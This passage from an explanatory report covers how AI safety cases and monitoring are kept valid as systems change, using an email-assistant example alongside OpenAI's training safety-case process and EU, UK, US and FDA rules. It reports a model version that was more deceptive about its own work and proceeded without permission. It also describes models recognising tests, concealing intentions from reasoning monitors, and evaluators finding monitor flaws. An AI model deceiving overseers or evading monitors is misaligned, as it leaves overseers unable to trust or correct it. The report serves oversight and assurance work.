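
| Activity | Timing | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | When evidence or an approval expires, with approvals lasting at most 90 days | Whether the evidence and approval are still in date |
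| Monitoring | Daily automatic checks and a weekly review by a person | Whether a measurement has crossed a limit set in advance |
| Scheduled challenge | Monthly | Whether safeguards and monitors still work when something fails |
| Reassessment after an event | After a component changes, or after an incident, near miss or grant of new authority | Whether particular evidence still holds |

For the email assistant, monitoring might count the messages that the permission check blocks each day. If the count suddenly falls to zero, attacks may have stopped or the monitor may have broken. A scheduled challenge would distinguish the two by sending a forbidden message through a test account and checking whether anyone responds.

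*R-BED* also tests human approval. Reviewers who approve nearly everything within seconds may not be reading what they approve, so testers plant known errors under a normal workload and count how many the reviewers catch. Testers should also count the good messages that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

*R-BED* is a specification by one independent researcher, who says nobody has tested whether it improves decisions or how much work keeping the records would take in a large organisation. Its timings, thresholds and tables are illustrative defaults that aren't based on data. For example, the refund agent's limit of 10% on successful attacks was meant only for a small pilot in which people still approved refunds.

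*A Structured Approach* treats continuous evolution as one of four recurring problems that developers can address with a reusable pattern of argument. Its pattern for managing updates and redeployment is part of a wider proposal to connect claims to live measurements. Software would update the case after each round of design or testing. A government body or accredited outsider would check that the evidence was genuine and complete, and a registry would keep each approved version so that auditors could trace changes.

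Automatic updates would save the email team a lot of clerical work, but they can cover only what someone has chosen to measure. A live count of mail sent outside the company would stay at zero while the new calendar tool leaked data through invitations. A person still has to check whether each change has broken the argument, even when the numbers haven't moved.

### Reusing a proof after the weights change

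Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input in a stated range. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, which mainly concerns vehicles and robots, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn that this method scales poorly to large models and that people often can't specify correct behaviour precisely enough. They recommend concentrating proofs on the components and interfaces whose behaviour people can specify precisely. They also treat each learned component's written assumptions and guarantees as versioned documents that have to be updated along with the model and its training data.

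A proof about a neural network concerns its exact weights, but a small update need not invalidate the conclusion. Suppose engineers have proved that, for every input in some range, the network scores the right answer at least *m* higher than any other. If they can also prove that an update changes each score by at most *d* within that range, the gap can shrink by at most 2*d*. The network still gives the right answer as long as

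2*d* < *m*.

If *m* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.1, a gap of at least 0.2 remains. If *d* is 0.25, the old proof no longer shows that the updated network is right for every input. It may still be, but the engineers need a new proof.

Some of the work of verifying a network may be reusable after the network changes. A verification program often divides a hard problem into many easier cases, and finding good divisions takes much of its time. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare and colleagues, 2023) describes IVAN, a program that starts from the divisions that worked for the original network. IVAN was 2.4 times as fast on average as existing methods for small image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for a set of networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. Each of the aircraft networks has 300 artificial neurons and about 13,000 weights, while large language models have billions of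 weights. For models that large, no method gives the email team a reusable proof that its model will resist malicious emails.

A proof about the permission check avoids the difficulty, because it never mentions the model's weights.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A developer may need a safety case before its product is finished. In September 2026, after the incidents described in the previous section, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

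卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the process:

1. The training team writes a case covering how it will train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, review the case. Any one of them can stop the run.
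4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
5. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company activates a plan to pause every affected run.

The last step corresponds to the email team's change tracing, but new knowledge can trigger it even when no component has changed, much as in the Common Criteria procedure for unchanged products described in the opening section.

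The guidelines also affect what evidence a case can use. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set levels that would block further progress, because good behaviour is weak evidence when a model recognises the test. OpenAI also recommends hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automatic graders used in training. If those graders rewarded harmless-looking reasoning, the model might learn to conceal its intentions, which would make monitors that read the reasoning less useful.

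These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how employees or customers later use a model. By November, however, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi), the commentator doubts whether the proposals would be enough but thinks they would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out. The article also discusses a model that shows why an assurance case can't simply pass from one version to the next. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue without permission. OpenAI cancelled its release but hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. Evidence about the base model's knowledge might carry over to the resulting models, but their honesty would need new tests.

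### When the decision comes first

A safety case can become a way to justify a decision managers have already made. If the email team promises customers a launch date before writing its case, it could define the attacker narrowly, choose claims that are easy to support and stop testing after a good result. Every sentence in the finished document could still be true, but a reader couldn't tell which questions the team had avoided.

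This has happened in aviation, with fatal results. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. OpenAI hopes to match the aviation industry's rigour, but even that industry has produced safety cases that mainly confirmed what their writers already believed.

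One remedy is to fix the thresholds before testing. *R-BED* supports a claim about a rate only if the developer chose the maximum acceptable rate beforehand and the upper confidence bound doesn't exceed that rate. Otherwise, after the email team's nine successes, a manager could call 0.9% "about 1%" and approve the launch. But the team could still choose a lenient threshold at the start or test against weak attacks.

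Independent review can catch some of those choices. *R-BED* grades evidence by who produced it: the team that built the system, a separate team under the same managers, an independent department, or an outside organisation with no commercial interest in the result. For a high-consequence harm, the builders' evidence isn't enough, and the person who approves deployment can't also be responsible for the evaluation or the business.

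OpenAI's dissent report and vetoes provide some of this separation, but everyone involved still works for a company that benefits from releasing models. The outside assessors described in the previous section are more independent. According to thezvi, Apollo Research will examine what training rewarded, whether strong tests lead models to undermine their developer, whether models have attempted this during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo also plans to list the questions it could not assess, which would help readers notice an omission.

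Two such reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has since patched them, but neither group had verified the repairs. Under *R-BED*, each repair would count as a new claim that needs its own evidence. A safety case that relied on the monitor should therefore cite tests of the repaired version rather than the company's statement that it had fixed the faults.

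Outside review works only if the reviewers do it properly. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser too, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had approved the work without adequately checking it. Rules also can't replace the reviewers' judgement, because *R-BED*'s own rules are for checking the quality of a record rather than the safety of the system. A reviewer of the email assistant's case should be able to attack the assistant, read the failed tests and propose claims that the team left out.

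### When rules require a new assessment

Laws and standards also have to distinguish changes that need a new assessment from those that don't. They use different tests, partly because they govern different products.

| Rule | Status | What triggers new work |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law for high-risk systems | A "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Changes that increase a model's capabilities or risk, with regular checks of its safety report |
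| UK code of practice for AI cyber security | Voluntary | A major system update |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Law for frontier developers | A new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, which requires a new public report |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) change plans | Regulation of medical devices | A significant change outside the approved plan, which generally requires a new submission |

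Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the original assessment. An ordinary email assistant would probably not be high-risk, but one that screened job applications could be. The duties for listed high-risk uses now start in December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start in August 2028.

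The FDA uses a similar idea for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can include in its application a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time.

The email team could write such a plan for its input filter. The plan might allow weekly retraining on newly discovered attacks, provided the assistant passes the regression suite and the resistance test afterwards. Changing which emails the filter examines would fall outside the plan and reopen the case. The plan saves work only for changes the team can describe in advance, so it wouldn't cover a provider's unexplained model update.

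The EU code depends more on changes in capability and risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet EU and Californian requirements. It covers models available to the public, and some internal models for the risk that they might evade oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations, such as a new tool, increase the risk.

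Senate Bill 53 leaves developers more discretion. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures, and must review that framework at least once a year. Outsiders can then criticise the company's criteria, but two companies could treat the same change differently.

The UK code has the plainest rule for security, which is that developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat security testing and evaluation. The European standards body ETSI has based a standard, EN 304 223, on the code. Neither defines a major update numerically, so the email team would still have to make the same judgement it makes when tracing changes.

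A rented model creates a further difficulty, because the provider knows what changed and the email team knows how the assistant uses the model. The EU code and Senate Bill 53 focus on very serious harms, so an update that doubled the success rate of malicious emails against one office assistant might trigger neither. The UK code comes closest to addressing the problem, because it also asks developers to help operators evaluate model changes, for example by offering early access and versions that stay fixed. The code is voluntary, so the team should put early access and fixed versions in its contract with the provider.
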